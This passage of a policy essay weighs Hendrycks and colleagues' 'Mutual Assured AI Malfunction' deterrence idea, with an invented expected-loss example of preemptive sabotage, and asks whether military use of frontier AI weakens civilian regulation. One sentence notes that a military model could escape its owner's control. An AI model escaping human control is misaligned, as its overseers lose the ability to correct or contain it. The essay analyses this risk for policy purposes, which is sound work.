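Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of restraint that does not need a treaty. They argue that a state seeking sole control of superintelligence could put its rivals at its mercy if it succeeds, or release a system that nobody controls if it fails. Its rivals therefore have reason to threaten sabotage, from covert interference with training to cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, strikes on data centres, and a state that expects its project to be sabotaged has little reason to start it.

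They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear standoff of mutual assured destruction. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position, because an AI project is relatively easy to sabotage. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to say clearly which steps would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and let one another see some of what happens inside them.

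History gives some support to the idea that fear of retaliation can restrain states, since it kept Britain and Germany from using gas against each other in the Second World War. But everyone could see the line between using gas and not using it.

The main objection to sabotage is that nobody knows what would trigger it. A nuclear power retaliates once there is little doubt that it has been attacked, but a saboteur has to act before its rival succeeds, on uncertain evidence about what the rival is building and why. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to expect mistakes. States may disagree about who is ahead, and fear of a first strike can make them quick to attack even if the fear is unjustified.

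An invented example shows how this could go wrong. A state thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival's new data centre is part of a bid for dominance, which would mean a loss of 100 for the state. Sabotage would certainly stop the bid but carry a 15 per cent chance of a war in which the state would lose 50. The expected loss is 10 from waiting and 7.5 from sabotage, so the state attacks even though it thinks the data centre is 90 per cent likely to be harmless. The rival, reasoning the same way, may decide to strike first.

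Hendrycks and colleagues recognise part of the problem, since they list defining the thresholds and monitoring rival projects among the hardest tasks in AI deterrence. If states could do both well, they would also have much of what they need to verify an agreement, which would carry less risk of war. Sabotage looks more useful as a last resort for enforcing a known limit than as a replacement for one. It might also help with Gan's clock, because a state that could disable a cheat's data centre would not have to win the race to restart.

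### When frontier AI becomes a military asset

A defender of Hinton's inference can reply that the difference between weapons and frontier AI is disappearing. The Pentagon already uses frontier models on classified networks and wants the newest ones within 30 days of release. If frontier AI determines who wins wars, defence departments will resist limits on it as they resist limits on drones, and a government that could regulate it as a civilian product may no longer want to.

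The reply is strongest on military value. Hendrycks and colleagues write that AI's promise of military dominance is already "stoking a bitter race", and they do not expect voluntary pauses by companies to change that. Military value can also make governments developers. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, to acquire AGI. A government with such a programme would itself be racing other states and could no longer be a neutral regulator.

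Some of the differences between weapons and frontier AI would remain even if a model were built for military use. It would still need huge numbers of chips. It could also still escape the control of the army that owned it, and the army could not confine the resulting harm to an enemy, as it might hope to do with a drone. Governments could also regulate making a model separately from using it. A limit on the largest training runs would restrict an army less than a ban on military use, because the army could still use any model that already existed.

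Much therefore depends on whether companies or defence departments train frontier models. As long as armies buy their models from companies that also sell to civilians, rules for those companies also cover the armies' suppliers. The European Commission can examine a model on the European market even if the Pentagon also uses it. It could not examine a model that a defence department trained in secret for its own use, and the exemption that Hinton complains about would then cover frontier models.
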